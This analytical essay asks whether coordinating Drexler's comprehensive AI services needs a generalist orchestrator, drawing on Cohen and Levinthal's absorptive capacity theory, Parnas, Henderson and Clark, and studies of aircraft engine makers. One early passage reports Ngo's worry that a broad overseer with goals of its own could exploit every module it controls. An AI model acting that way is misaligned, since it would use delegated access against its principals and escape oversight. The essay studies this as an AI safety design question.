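# Absorptive capacity and whether coordinating specialized AI services requires a generalist

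## The question and the ideas behind it

Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. The idea comes from the study of firms. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, started from an older suggestion that most innovations are borrowed rather than invented, and asked what lets a firm borrow well. They argued that it depends on prior related knowledge, which is whatever the firm already knows that bears on the new material, from a shared language to the latest research in a field. They also thought it critical to know "who knows what", meaning which people inside or outside the firm have the expertise for a given problem, and a manager can know this without being able to do the work.

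Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of how advanced AI might develop. Eric Drexler proposed it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an alternative to the picture then common in writing on AI safety, in which a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), competent at almost any intellectual task, improves itself and acts on the world in pursuit of its own goals. In CAIS, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service more tightly as an AI system whose results, resources and running time are all limited by the task. The task doesn't necessarily limit what the system knows. A system that translates, to take a standard example, may draw on chemistry, history and engineering even though it only turns one text into another.

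The set of services is comprehensive because it includes the service of developing new ones. If no service exists for a task, a development service can build it, so Drexler treats the "C" in CAIS as equivalent to the "G" in AGI. No single service needs every competence, but something has to connect them, and in Drexler's model that is also done by services. Complex services combine specialized providers, "some of which provide the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". In the fully developed version, coordination also gives the user one seamless interface to everything else. Drexler expected this arrangement to be easier to test and check than one opaque agent, which is the safety argument at issue.

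Writers who apply absorptive capacity to AI usually apply it to the organizations that use AI. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) uses the concept to explain why companies with access to the same AI model get such different results from it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) is closer to the question here because it treats the AI system as the newcomer that lacks an organization's background knowledge. A coordinating service resembles a firm in that it draws on other systems for knowledge it lacks. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about firms, and if the parallel holds, the service can use that knowledge only to the extent that it already has related knowledge. A coordinator for every kind of service would then need some knowledge of nearly everything, which would make it the kind of broad system that Drexler's model was supposed to make unnecessary.

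Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, raised much the same worry without the management theory. Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining bounded modules to do well on new tasks "will require a broad understanding of the world", and an overseer trained to do it could be dangerous if it had goals of its own, because it could use all the modules. Ngo guessed Drexler would reply that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services. The real disagreement would then be over how well such an overseer could compete.

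### Models, agents and orchestrators

Much of the recent evidence on coordination comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, made of many simple, connected computing units, that has been trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Its parameter count is the number of adjustable values in the network, so a model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalizing undesirable ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a common scoring rule. Good benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

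An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions such as running a program or searching the web and responding to the results. The safety literature that Drexler was answering often used the word to mean the self-directed general system described above. Drexler did not object to agents in the narrower sense, and counted stable, task-bound agents among the services.

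The orchestrator is the AI or human that divides a task, calls services, judges their results and combines them. A worker is a model or tool that the orchestrator calls. In *AOrchestra* (2026) the orchestrator can act directly, hand a subtask to another agent as it would call any tool, or finish. The design is in ordinary use, and *MS-Eval* (2026) lists the programming tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support it. A worker's job can be very small. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a lending example in which one worker extracts an applicant's data from the loan documents, another computes a preliminary credit score and another drafts a risk assessment. Later agents validate and consolidate these outputs.

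The sub-agents in *MS-Eval* are narrow because each has a specialized prompt, a short list of permitted tools and a view of only its own subtask. The model underneath may know as much as the model directing them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay that looks back at Drexler's report after more than four years, finds that the report's main gap was its neglect of foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many uses. The report left its readers imagining a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy. A service that knows only its own field is therefore somewhat idealized, but it is still the clearest case for stating the argument.

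### The argument in steps

1. Using outside knowledge needs prior related knowledge.
2. Calling a specialized service is a use of outside knowledge.
3. A comprehensive set of services spans most fields.
4. So the orchestrator of that set needs knowledge related to most fields.
5. The safety argument for separate services depends on no component being that broad.
6. So the safety argument is weakened.

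Step 1 extends Cohen and Levinthal's claim about firms and their employees to anything that uses knowledge. Step 2 applies the theory to AI by analogy, but a firm that absorbs a new technology has learned something, whereas a program that sends a request and receives a number may have learned nothing. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, given what Drexler means by "comprehensive".

Step 4 follows from the first three only if one orchestrator serves the whole set. The step describes a generalist, a system with working knowledge in most of the fields a task may touch. Drexler held a view that counts against it. For example, a company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Drexler wrote that managing across those tasks has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge central to each.

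Step 5 is an interpretation of Drexler's case, not a premise he states in those words. In his translation example, he accepted that a safe service could have very broad knowledge of the world. "Related knowledge" can also mean anything from a shared vocabulary to real expertise, and the argument works only if the breadth that step 4 requires is the same breadth that step 5 rules out. If an orchestrator needs only a few hundred words of each field's vocabulary, then even that much must undermine safety for the argument to work. The conclusion is worded modestly, as "weakened", so a person could accept all six steps and still prefer services to a single agent.

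### A bridge and five services

Suppose a city owns a ninety-year-old steel road bridge, and the council must decide whether to reinforce it. Five AI services are available. One inspects photographs for cracks and corrosion, one simulates the structure under load, one estimates costs, one forecasts traffic, and one drafts contracts. An orchestrator receives the council's question and must return a recommendation. A city engineer could do this job, but suppose an AI system does it.

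The orchestrator first has to choose services. The council's question mentions neither photographs nor simulations, so the orchestrator must recognize that the state of the steel matters and that the inspection service can report on it. Ideally, it also notices that none of the five services deals with foundations, which matter because rivers wash away the ground around bridge piers. This choice bears on step 1, because recognizing the value of outside knowledge is the first of the abilities that make up absorptive capacity. The orchestrator might choose well because it knows some engineering, or because it has a directory of which services have succeeded at which sorts of request, which would be knowledge of who knows what. How much breadth step 4 can require depends partly on which of these two kinds of knowledge is enough.

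Then it divides the task. The simulation needs the remaining thickness of the corroded steel, which must come from the inspection, and the weight of future trucks, which must come from the traffic forecast. An instruction to "check for rust" would produce a list of rusty places, but the simulation needs measurements in millimetres. Somebody also has to propose a reinforcement scheme before the cost service can price one, and it is not obvious whose job that is. These problems bear most directly on step 4, because writing a usable assignment seems to require some idea of what the field can deliver and in what form. Drexler's remark about limited overlap amounts to a claim that a rough idea can be enough.

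Choosing workers and dividing the task need not happen in that order, or in the same component. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes a system that gives these jobs to separate components. The planner, a language model, breaks the task into subtasks without any information about the workers. The matcher, which has already tested every worker on a fixed set of tasks, then gives the planner an estimate of how well the available pool could handle each subtask, without identifying any worker. The planner uses this to decide the form of the work for each subtask (for example, one worker alone, several in debate, or one whose answer others review), and the matcher picks the workers. The planner writes its subtasks as a graph in which they can depend on one another, but the dependencies can't form a circle. In the bridge example they do: the repair method determines how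 long the road must close, the closure changes the traffic, and the traffic limits which methods the city can tolerate. The planner would have to decide which of these dependencies to leave out.

The orchestrator judges the results that come back. Suppose the simulation reports that the bridge can carry 1.3 times the load the regulations require. The figure may be wrong because the simulation is poor, because the inspection service mistook a water stain for a crack, or because the assignment gave the wrong grade of steel. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes an orchestrator that reads its workers' reports as they arrive and can send another worker to verify when a report reveals a gap or a disputed claim. If it reaches its time limit first, it returns the supported findings and a list of what remains open. For the bridge, a check might mean a second simulation or a technician with an ultrasonic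 gauge. But something has to recognize that the 1.3 figure needs checking. Step 1 includes taking knowledge in, as opposed to merely receiving it, among the things that need background. Step 4 is also relevant, because a separate verifier (a person, model or program that decides whether a piece of work is correct) might recognize the need for a check instead of the orchestrator.

Last, the orchestrator uses the results together. Some of this work is clerical, such as copying the tonnage of steel from the cost estimate into the draft contract. Other work requires noticing when results don't fit together. For example, the traffic forecast may show heavy trucks doubling after a port expansion, while the simulation used today's truck numbers. Each result is correct on its own terms, but a recommendation based on both is wrong. Step 2 depends on the difference between these kinds of work. Copying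 a tonnage is hardly the application of knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal had in mind, but catching the mismatch over trucks looks much more like it.

The bridge involves five fields, or six with the foundations. An orchestrator that handled only bridges would need only some knowledge of those fields, and nobody would call it a generalist. Step 3 extends the argument because the same orchestrator may get a question about a hospital's drug purchases tomorrow and a tax dispute the day after. The city could instead keep a different orchestrator for each kind of question, or split the work among several components as Wu and Lu did. Step 5 is about single components, so under either arrangement one would have to assess the breadth of each component separately.

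## What Cohen and Levinthal argued and what their data show

Step 1 of the argument, that using outside knowledge requires related prior knowledge, began as a claim about memory. Cohen and Levinthal drew on psychologists who thought that people store a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have. Someone with many concepts, and many connections between them, has more to link a new one to. Repetition alone helps much less, since learners can hear a word a hundred times without learning it if they don't yet have the ideas behind it. People can also learn something in name only and never use it because they lack the context to understand it.

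Their clearest example comes from programming. In 1984 Anderson, Farrell and Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who already knew Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant. A year later Pirolli and Anderson found that almost all students wrote new programs by analogy with example programs, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked.

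Psychologists disagreed about why earlier learning helps. Some thought that people "learn to learn", so that practice on one task makes them better at learning the next. William Estes suspected that experienced learners may simply know more already and so have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal didn't need to settle this, since prior knowledge matters either way. But it matters for a coordinator of AI services, because if learning is a skill, a system could pick up an unfamiliar field quickly without broad knowledge. If Estes was right, it would have an advantage only in fields related to what it already knows.

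Cohen and Levinthal added that brief exposure to the relevant background isn't enough. They cited Harlow's work on series of related problems, which suggested that little carries over to the next series if practice stops before the learner has reliably mastered the current one. They also argued that when people can't predict which field useful information will come from, a diverse background makes it more likely that some of what they know will connect with it. The orchestrator in the bridge example is in this position, because its next question may be about a hospital's drug purchases. This argument implies that a narrow background makes a connection less likely, but it doesn't show that nobody can coordinate without a broad one.

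### From people to organizations

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on that of its employees but is not simply the sum, because it also depends on how knowledge moves between the outside world and the firm, and between departments. They based this on other people's studies of laboratories and manufacturers, not on fieldwork of their own. Those studies support some of their claims better than others.

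Some firms rely on gatekeepers, employees who watch for technical developments outside the firm and translate them into a form their colleagues can understand. Gatekeepers matter most when their colleagues' expertise differs greatly from that of the outside sources. When the expertise is similar, colleagues can understand the material without help, though a gatekeeper may still save them the trouble of looking for it.

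A gatekeeper alone isn't enough, because colleagues need some background to use outside knowledge even when it has been translated well for them. Cohen and Levinthal thought the level of background needed might be "rather high" where specialists differ greatly in what they know. They also thought that in fields that change quickly, one central gatekeeper may be a poor link if nobody can tell in advance where in the firm a piece of outside knowledge belongs. The firm then does better to expose a fairly wide range of employees to the outside.

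In the bridge example, the orchestrator acts as a gatekeeper when it passes the inspection results to the simulation service. If the parallel holds, a more knowledgeable orchestrator would not help a simulation service that can't interpret what it receives. The workers would need some of the related knowledge themselves.

Specialists need enough shared language to communicate, but a group whose members all share the same specialized language may lose touch with everyone else. In the extreme case, it rejects ideas because they came from elsewhere, which managers call the not-invented-here syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal thought this might explain why Katz and Allen (1982) found that project groups communicated less with outsiders the longer the group had been together. Their ideal was therefore partial overlap, with each specialist also knowing things that the others don't. They gave no measure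 of how much overlap is enough, but they cited Clark and Fujimoto's finding that the speed of product development depended strongly on links between the problem-solving of different units. A unit that simply hands its design to the next one is likely to have more trouble, and much of an orchestrator's job is handing work over.

The passage most favourable to the argument about AI concerns breadth. Japanese firms often moved their research staff into marketing and manufacturing for several years. Cohen and Levinthal inferred that people need fairly intense experience in each area, and that breadth of knowledge "cannot be superficial to be effective". If that applies to AI, an orchestrator with a few hundred words of each field's vocabulary would not be good enough. But the evidence is weak, because managers may have chosen long postings in the belief that they worked better or for unrelated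 reasons, and Cohen and Levinthal cited no comparison with short ones. The researchers were also learning only two or three functions of a single company, whereas step 4 concerns most of the fields in an economy.

It's also unclear from the paper whether any one person has to be broad. Cohen and Levinthal wrote that a firm's absorptive capacity doesn't reside in any single individual but depends on "links across a mosaic of individual capabilities". By that account, a set of AI services could have great absorptive capacity with no generalist among them. But two pages later they argued that, for complex technology, different kinds of knowledge "must coexist to some degree in the same minds". That passage is about combining technical competence with familiarity with the firm's own needs and routines. To meet this standard, a coordinator would have to know its client well and know the technology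 at hand, but not every other technology.

Cohen and Levinthal also included knowledge of who knows what in absorptive capacity, alongside technical knowledge and not as a replacement for it. They thought that employees with a wide network, including close relationships with buyers and suppliers, get more out of what they know themselves. So their paper gives little support to the idea that a good directory of services could replace all understanding of the work, though it doesn't rule that out.

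### Buying the capacity, and losing it

Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm without the necessary background could only partly make up for it by hiring people, paying consultants or acquiring another company when it has to integrate the new capacity with its other activities. Much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm, and some of it is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by working there and can't easily write it down. Lee and Allen found in 1982 that new technical staff took considerable time to integrate, particularly those who worked on developing products and processes. Cohen and Levinthal also quoted V. A. Vyssotsky's defence of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He argued that the researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's own problems, which was why the company didn't leave all its research to outside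 organizations.

All of this concerns buying the ability to absorb knowledge, whereas buying a finished result may not involve learning at all. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation to spread faster when it comes fully built into equipment, because users then need less expertise of their own.

Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm that stops investing in a quickly moving field may never be able to use new knowledge from that field, however valuable it is. They called this "lockout." Without the background, the firm can't recognize early signs that a technology will matter, so its low opinion of the field doesn't change. Because new knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, a late starter also has to spend more to reach any given level, and staying out may by then be rational. Robert Reich, for example, feared in 1987 that Monsanto had made an irreversible exit when it stopped manufacturing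 one type of silicon.

An orchestrator with no knowledge of rivers could have the first of these problems. It wouldn't detect that no service covers the bridge's foundations, and the other services' results wouldn't reveal the gap. The cost problem applies less to orchestrators, because a developer can replace the model with one that already has the missing knowledge, which is quicker than retraining a firm's engineers.

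Later evidence on whether the capacity builds up over time is mixed. *The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018), a meta-analysis of 241 studies, found that absorptive capacity does not necessarily grow as firms get older or larger. Among mature firms, the older ones tended to have less of it, while age made no difference among young firms. Among small firms, the larger ones tended to have more capacity, but among large firms they tended to have less. A University of Amsterdam thesis, *Meta-analytic research on absorptive capacity and entrepreneurial engagement* (2023), compared sources of absorptive capacity that depend on a firm's past with those that depend on what its managers do. It found that the managers' actions tended to be more strongly associated with absorptive capacity. However, *The Measurement of Absorptive Capacity from an Economics Perspective* (Harris and Yan,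 2018), which used surveys of British firms from 2004 to 2014, found that firms' levels of absorptive capacity persisted. These findings can all be true, because a firm can stay at much the same level for years without accumulating anything. Together they make lockout look less inevitable than it did in 1990.

### The formal model

Cohen and Levinthal had published a mathematical version of the idea a year earlier, in their 1989 paper "Innovation and Learning: The Two Faces of R&D". (R&D is research and development.) Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe what economists had assumed until then. A firm's discoveries partly leak out to its rivals, and since the firm can't keep all the benefit, it has less reason to pay for research. Economists call these leaks spillovers. Cohen and Levinthal's addition was that R&D has a second product besides new information,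 namely the ability to use information that others have produced. For a single firm, the model is:

z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the technological knowledge that the firm gains.
- M is the firm's own R&D.
- ΣMⱼ is the R&D of all its rivals added together.
- θ is the share of the rivals' R&D that spills over, from 0 to 1.
- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science.
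- γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, which is the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use, also from 0 to 1.

The important assumption is that γ rises with the firm's own R&D and, for a given amount of R&D, is lower where the outside knowledge is harder to learn.

Suppose a firm does 10 units of R&D and its rivals do 100. Half of the rivals' work spills over and outside science supplies another 50 units, so 100 outside units are available. If γ is 0.1, the firm can use 10 of them, which brings its total to 20 with its own R&D. If γ is 0.6, it can use 60, and its total is 70. The firm does the same amount of R&D in both cases, so in this model the difference must come from how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. A firm facing the harder material would need to do more R&D to reach a γ of 0.6.

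The same example shows why spillovers could encourage research. If one more unit of R&D raises γ from 0.10 to 0.12, the firm's total goes from 20 to 11 + 12 = 23, a gain of three units, only one of which is the firm's own discovery. If all of the rivals' work spills over instead of half, the outside pool grows to 150, and the same extra unit of R&D takes the total from 25 to 29, a gain of four. An extra unit of research is therefore worth more when there is more to absorb. But the firm's own discoveries also leak to its rivals, which weakens its incentive to do research, and Cohen and Levinthal showed that either effect can be the larger one. Spillovers are more likely to encourage R&D where learning is difficult and where a rival's progress does the firm little harm.

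At the other extreme, Cohen and Levinthal allowed that some knowledge may be so easy to use that it requires no special expertise. In that case, a firm's own R&D has no effect on its absorptive capacity. This matters for step 1 because, in the model, the need for prior knowledge varies in degree and can fall to zero.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, accepted the general idea but found two faults in the model. First, γ depends on the firm's own R&D but not on how much research its rivals do, so a firm that can use 60 of 100 units of their research can also use 600,000 of a million with no extra effort. Second, Cohen and Levinthal assumed that harder material always makes the firm's own R&D more useful for absorbing it. Leahy and Neary pointed out that this can't hold at every level of difficulty, because additional R&D barely helps once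 material is nearly impossible to absorb. In their version, the usefulness of R&D first rises with difficulty and then falls.

The first fault is more serious for a comprehensive set of AI services, where the amount of outside knowledge is enormous. The model also has a single γ for everything outside the firm, so it can't represent a firm that understands chemistry but not law. Step 4 depends on whether capacity in one field helps with another, which the equation doesn't address. Cohen and Levinthal came closest to addressing it in their 1990 paper, where they conjectured that as an industry draws on more fields, its firms will do more R&D to build absorptive capacity in each. Their example was car manufacturers, who were starting to need microelectronics and ceramics.

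### The test

Nobody can observe γ directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea by looking at R&D spending. If R&D builds absorptive capacity, firms should spend more on R&D where there is more outside knowledge to gain, and the increase should be larger where that knowledge is harder to learn.

Cohen and Levinthal had data on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms, across 151 lines of business. For each unit they calculated company-financed R&D as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, R&D laboratory managers had rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their line of business. Cohen and Levinthal classed biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics as basic sciences and the other seven, such as metallurgy and medical science, as applied. They assumed that basic science is harder for a firm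 to learn from because it is less targeted to the firm's needs.

The estimates were 0.189 for basic science and -0.080 for applied science. They come from the 1,302 units that did some R&D, and they allow for the data being noisier for some units than for others. A unit with sales of $100 million would on average spend about $189,000 more on R&D if managers in its industry rated a basic science one point more relevant, and about $80,000 less if they rated an applied science one point more relevant. The difference between the two estimates was statistically significant with all three methods Cohen and Levinthal tried.

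When Cohen and Levinthal estimated each field separately, every applied science except computer science had a lower figure than the basic sciences. They suggested that computer science was an exception because it was advancing quickly, which would make it harder to keep up with. That's plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

Cohen and Levinthal found a similar pattern when they compared sources of knowledge. R&D spending responded most to the importance of universities, then government laboratories, then suppliers of materials, then suppliers of equipment. They had predicted this order, from the least targeted knowledge to the most, although not every difference between adjacent sources was statistically significant. They also looked at spillovers in four industries that had enough data. In chemicals and electrical equipment, R&D spending rose with spillovers, contrary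 to the usual view. They reported no such result for the other two, food processing and machinery.

All of these figures measure how much firms spent on R&D in response to incentives to learn, not how well they used outside knowledge. A business unit that spent heavily on research and absorbed nothing would still count in favour of the theory. Cohen and Levinthal were open about treating the response of spending as "an indication of the empirical importance of absorptive capacity". They didn't test several of the steps between that response and the actual use of outside knowledge. Firms in industries close to basic science may also have had other reasons to spend more. The data have no bearing on gatekeepers, overlap or superficial breadth, because a unit's R&D budget doesn't show who in it knew what.

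Later researchers have come closer to measuring firms' use of other people's research. Leahy and Neary considered Wakelin's 1998 study perhaps the most persuasive. Wakelin used one dataset to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and another to measure spillovers. The innovators' exports were more sensitive to spillovers, as one would expect if those firms were better at using outside research.

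A more common test asks whether a firm's R&D earns higher returns when its rivals also do a lot of R&D, and usually finds that it does. *R&D/Returns Causality* questions this result because a firm that does half of its industry's research would seem to have little to learn from rivals that do 5% each. The rivals would seem to be the ones catching up. One possible explanation is that the link between spending and returns reflects something innate to the firm, a kind of organizational IQ, rather than absorbed knowledge. The difference would matter a good deal for AI, because a coordinator that does well through general ability might not need background in each field. However, such a system would be unlikely to reassure anyone worried about generalists.

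### What later researchers changed

In 2002, Zahra and George divided absorptive capacity into two parts. As Harris and Yan describe it, potential capacity is the ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, and realized capacity is the ability to transform and apply it. A firm can have potential capacity and still get no benefit. The same would be true of the orchestrator in the bridge example if it understood the traffic forecast and the simulation but failed to notice that they were based on different numbers of trucks.

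The distinction is a useful idea but hard to measure. Todorova and Durisin objected in 2007 that firms assimilate knowledge while they are applying it, and need not transform it first. Harris and Yan added that realized capacity shows up only when a firm's performance improves, so researchers can hardly separate it from its effects. Many researchers resort to asking managers. In one survey, Camisón and Forés had 952 Spanish firms rate themselves against their competitors from 1 to 5 on matters such as their "capacity to assimilate new technologies". A firm with poor absorptive capacity may not know that it has this weakness.

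In 1998, Lane and Lubatkin redefined absorptive capacity as relative to a particular teacher, a change that bears more directly on orchestrators. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, how well one firm learns from another depends on how similar the two are in their knowledge, structure, pay policies and ways of thinking about business. A firm may therefore learn easily from one partner and hardly at all from another. If the same is true of AI services, an orchestrator would need something in common with each service it learns from, though presumably not pay policies, and being well prepared for the structural simulation wouldn't help with the contracts. That makes step 4 stronger than it is in the 1989 model, provided that the orchestrator has to learn from its services at all.

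The term spread faster than agreement about what it meant. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, complained that papers on the subject were multiplying faster than knowledge about it was accumulating. Researchers have measured absorptive capacity by R&D spending, staff education, patents, how often a firm cites its own patents, and whether it exports. Some have applied the term to whole countries and measured it by the quality of government. Harris and Yan, citing a 2006 review by Lane, Koka and Pathak among other works, report a general consensus that neither R&D nor education captures the whole idea. The meaning of a claim that absorptive capacity improves results therefore depends on which measure was used. None of these measures directly captures the breadth that step 4 is about.

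With that caution, the pooled evidence favours the theory. Zou and colleagues found that absorptive capacity strongly predicts innovation and the transfer of knowledge between organizations, and that it improves financial performance only through those two. *The Context-Dependent Role Of Innovation As A Mediator Between Firm Capabilities*, a meta-analysis of 280 samples, also found that the financial benefit comes through innovation. Pu and Liu (2023), in *Is absorptive capacity the "panacea" for organizational development?*, found that the link between absorptive capacity and firm performance varied significantly with the economic setting, the kind of sample and the research method.

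The most recent meta-analysis, *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues, 2024), combined 145 studies of 434,985 firms. Firms with more absorptive capacity tended to innovate more across industries, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot. It was almost twice as strong in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early years, which Stettler and colleagues attribute to better communication and more sharing of information. It was also about twice as strong for bringing products to market as for inventing them. It was weaker where intellectual property is strongly protected, such as in North America and Europe.

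Stettler and colleagues also found that the average effect in low-technology manufacturing and services was twice that in high-technology industries. This is in tension with the 1990 paper, which argued that learning depends most on a firm's own research in the fields closest to basic science. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Cohen and Levinthal measured how much firms spend on R&D, while Stettler and colleagues measured how much innovation is associated with the absorptive capacity firms already have. The effect may be smaller in high-technology industries because most firms there have enough background knowledge to follow developments around them, so the remaining differences between them matter less. If so, related knowledge would matter a great deal up to some level and much less above it, and an orchestrator might need only to reach that level in each field.

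## When a buyer must understand what it buys

According to step 2 of the argument, calling a specialized service is the kind of use of outside knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal's theory covers. The obvious objection is that people often use products without learning what the makers know. A city, for example, can buy steel without employing a metallurgist. If calling a service is like buying steel, the theory barely applies, and the argument fails before the question of breadth arises.

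The economist Harold Demsetz built an account of firms on this observation in "The Theory of the Firm Revisited" (1988). Acquiring knowledge takes effort, so people specialize, and they would lose most of the benefit if everyone who used a specialist's results first had to learn the specialty. Demsetz described two ways to avoid that. A specialist can sell a product that works for people who couldn't have made it, or give directions, which takes much less effort than teaching someone enough to work out what to do. He thought these savings help explain where one firm ends and the next begins. Roughly, a steelmaker processes its material until a buyer who knows nothing about steelmaking can use it, and then sells it.

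Both ideas fit AI services quite well. A finished translation is a product. A structural service that replies "keep trucks over 20 tonnes off the bridge" gives a direction, which an orchestrator can pass on to the council without knowing any mechanics. But Demsetz added that facts are often useless to a buyer who hasn't mastered the theory that connects them. If the service replies instead that the bridge can carry 1.3 times the required load, the orchestrator has a fact, and what the council should do depends on the assumptions behind the figure.

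Software engineers deliberately try to create harmless ignorance. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of splitting a small program into modules, meaning pieces of work that different people could be responsible for. The program makes an index by repeatedly moving the first word of each line of text to the end and listing all the resulting versions alphabetically. "Old steel bridge" would also appear as "steel bridge old" and "bridge old steel".

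Most programmers would have drawn a flowchart and made each step a module: read the lines, rotate them, alphabetize them, print them. The modules all work directly on the same stored text, so whoever writes one has to know how the program stores it. If the team later decides to pack the characters differently, or to stop keeping all the text in memory, it has to change every module. Parnas instead gave the storage to one module. The others request, say, the third character of the second word of line five, and their programmers don't need to know how the text is stored. Either change then affects only the storage module. Parnas called this information hiding, because each module hides a design decision from the rest of the program.

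An AI service with a fixed interface is a module in this sense, and its developer can replace the model inside without telling anyone. But even in Parnas's example, the user of a module needs to know something about it. His storage module accepts only certain requests and passes control to an error routine when it gets a forbidden one. The user has to supply that routine, and so must have some idea of what can go wrong. Choosing the modules also took knowledge of the whole program, because it meant predicting which decisions were likely to change. Parnas admitted to making a mistake at this stage. He specified an order for the rotated lines that nobody needed, which ruled out a simpler design that produced them in alphabetical order from the start.

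The evidence is also slight. A good programmer could have written the whole program in a week or two, and Parnas had tried his version in undergraduate class projects. That it was easier to understand was, he wrote, his "subjective judgment". The general idea has still lasted well, and it fits Cohen and Levinthal's model, which allows for outside knowledge that requires no expertise. The remaining question is which service calls require no expertise. Manufacturers have faced a similar decision for decades, because they must decide how much to know about parts they don't make.

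### Knowing how the parts fit

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes component knowledge, which is about the design of each part of a product, from architectural knowledge, which is about how the parts work together. The designers of a room fan's controller, for example, may need to know a great deal about the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials. If an orchestrator's position is similar, it could need quite little related knowledge in each field, and most of the field could stay hidden, as Parnas recommended.

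The list of relevant facts can change without anyone noticing. Suppose a maker of large ceiling fans starts making small portable ones. It still needs a blade, a motor and a controller, and its engineers understand all of them. But the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, and the motor's size, the weight of the housing and the airflow affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark called this an architectural innovation. They thought it was harder to detect than a radical one, such as a move to central air conditioning, because every specialist still recognizes their own part and may assume they understand the new product.

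In one of their examples, from the 1970s, a carmaker's engineers used their usual methods to design a hood in a new high-strength steel, which allowed thinner and lighter panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The usual methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". The engineers had relied on a connection between the steel and the engine without knowing it existed.

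Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from a two-year study of companies that made photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected the costs and sales of every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed in that time, but the way the parts worked together changed four times. Each time, the leading firm failed to make the transition and a newcomer took over.

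Their most detailed example is Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. A contact aligner presses a mask, a kind of stencil, against the wafer and shines light through it. The contact can damage the mask, so a newer type, the proximity aligner, holds the mask slightly above the wafer. Kasper already had a mechanism for separating the two while the machine positioned them, so it modified that mechanism slightly and offered a proximity aligner. In the old machine, the accuracy of the gap hardly mattered, because the mask was touching the wafer by the time the light came on. In the new one, the mechanism had to hold the mask at exactly the right height and perfectly parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Whether it could do that depended on its connections to the rest of the machine as much as on its own design.

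When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in the customers' own processing, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner, a Kasper team judged it by the criteria Kasper used for its own machines and concluded that it was a copy. Canon made 67% of all proximity aligner sales up to 1986, and Kasper made 8%.

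This story is persuasive, but there are reasons for caution. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume production, and it changed its top managers several times. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of what they wanted to study. They relied heavily on people's memories, although they asked participants to correct the written histories. Kasper was designing its own machine, not buying one, so the case concerns what somebody has to know to make parts work together, whoever supplies them.

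Experience made things worse for Kasper's engineers, who knew which facts mattered in a contact aligner and had stopped paying attention to the others. An orchestrator that has learned from thousands of past jobs which figures to pass between its services could make the same mistake when a new job resembles the earlier ones only superficially.

### Outsourcing the part and keeping the knowledge

Aircraft engines are a closer match, because engine makers do buy important parts from outside. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied engine control systems and concluded that firms whose products combine many technologies need to know more than their own production requires. They attributed this to the technologies improving at different speeds, which puts the parts out of balance with one another, and to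 the parts interacting in ways that nobody can predict.

In *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, Prencipe (2004) drew on that joint work and described the evidence at greater length. He had conducted 27 interviews with engine makers and their suppliers and analysed patents from 1977 to 1996. Three companies, which he called A, B and C to protect their identities, held about 90% of the market for large turbofan engines.

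Engine control systems used to be hydromechanical, working by fluid pressure and moving parts. In the 1980s digital electronics replaced them. Company C had always bought its control systems at arm's length and knew little about electronics. It was slower than its rivals to recognize developments in the field, and then had trouble fitting the new systems into its engines. This looks like the beginning of what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout. But company C escaped by building its own expertise in digital electronics, partly through long-term research partnerships with universities, and it caught up without ever making the parts itself.

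Company C learned much more than how the parts fit together. The head of engine controls at one of the large manufacturers sorted the company's control patents by subject. Some were about the overall arrangement of the system. Others were about how individual units behave and even how they look physically, although company C had never designed or made any of them. According to Prencipe's interviews, the company needed this understanding to specify, assess and test the parts. Prencipe (2000) had already concluded that engine makers need a deep understanding of the inner functioning of components they buy. This suggests that an orchestrator would need to know more about the services it uses than the equivalent of torque and power.

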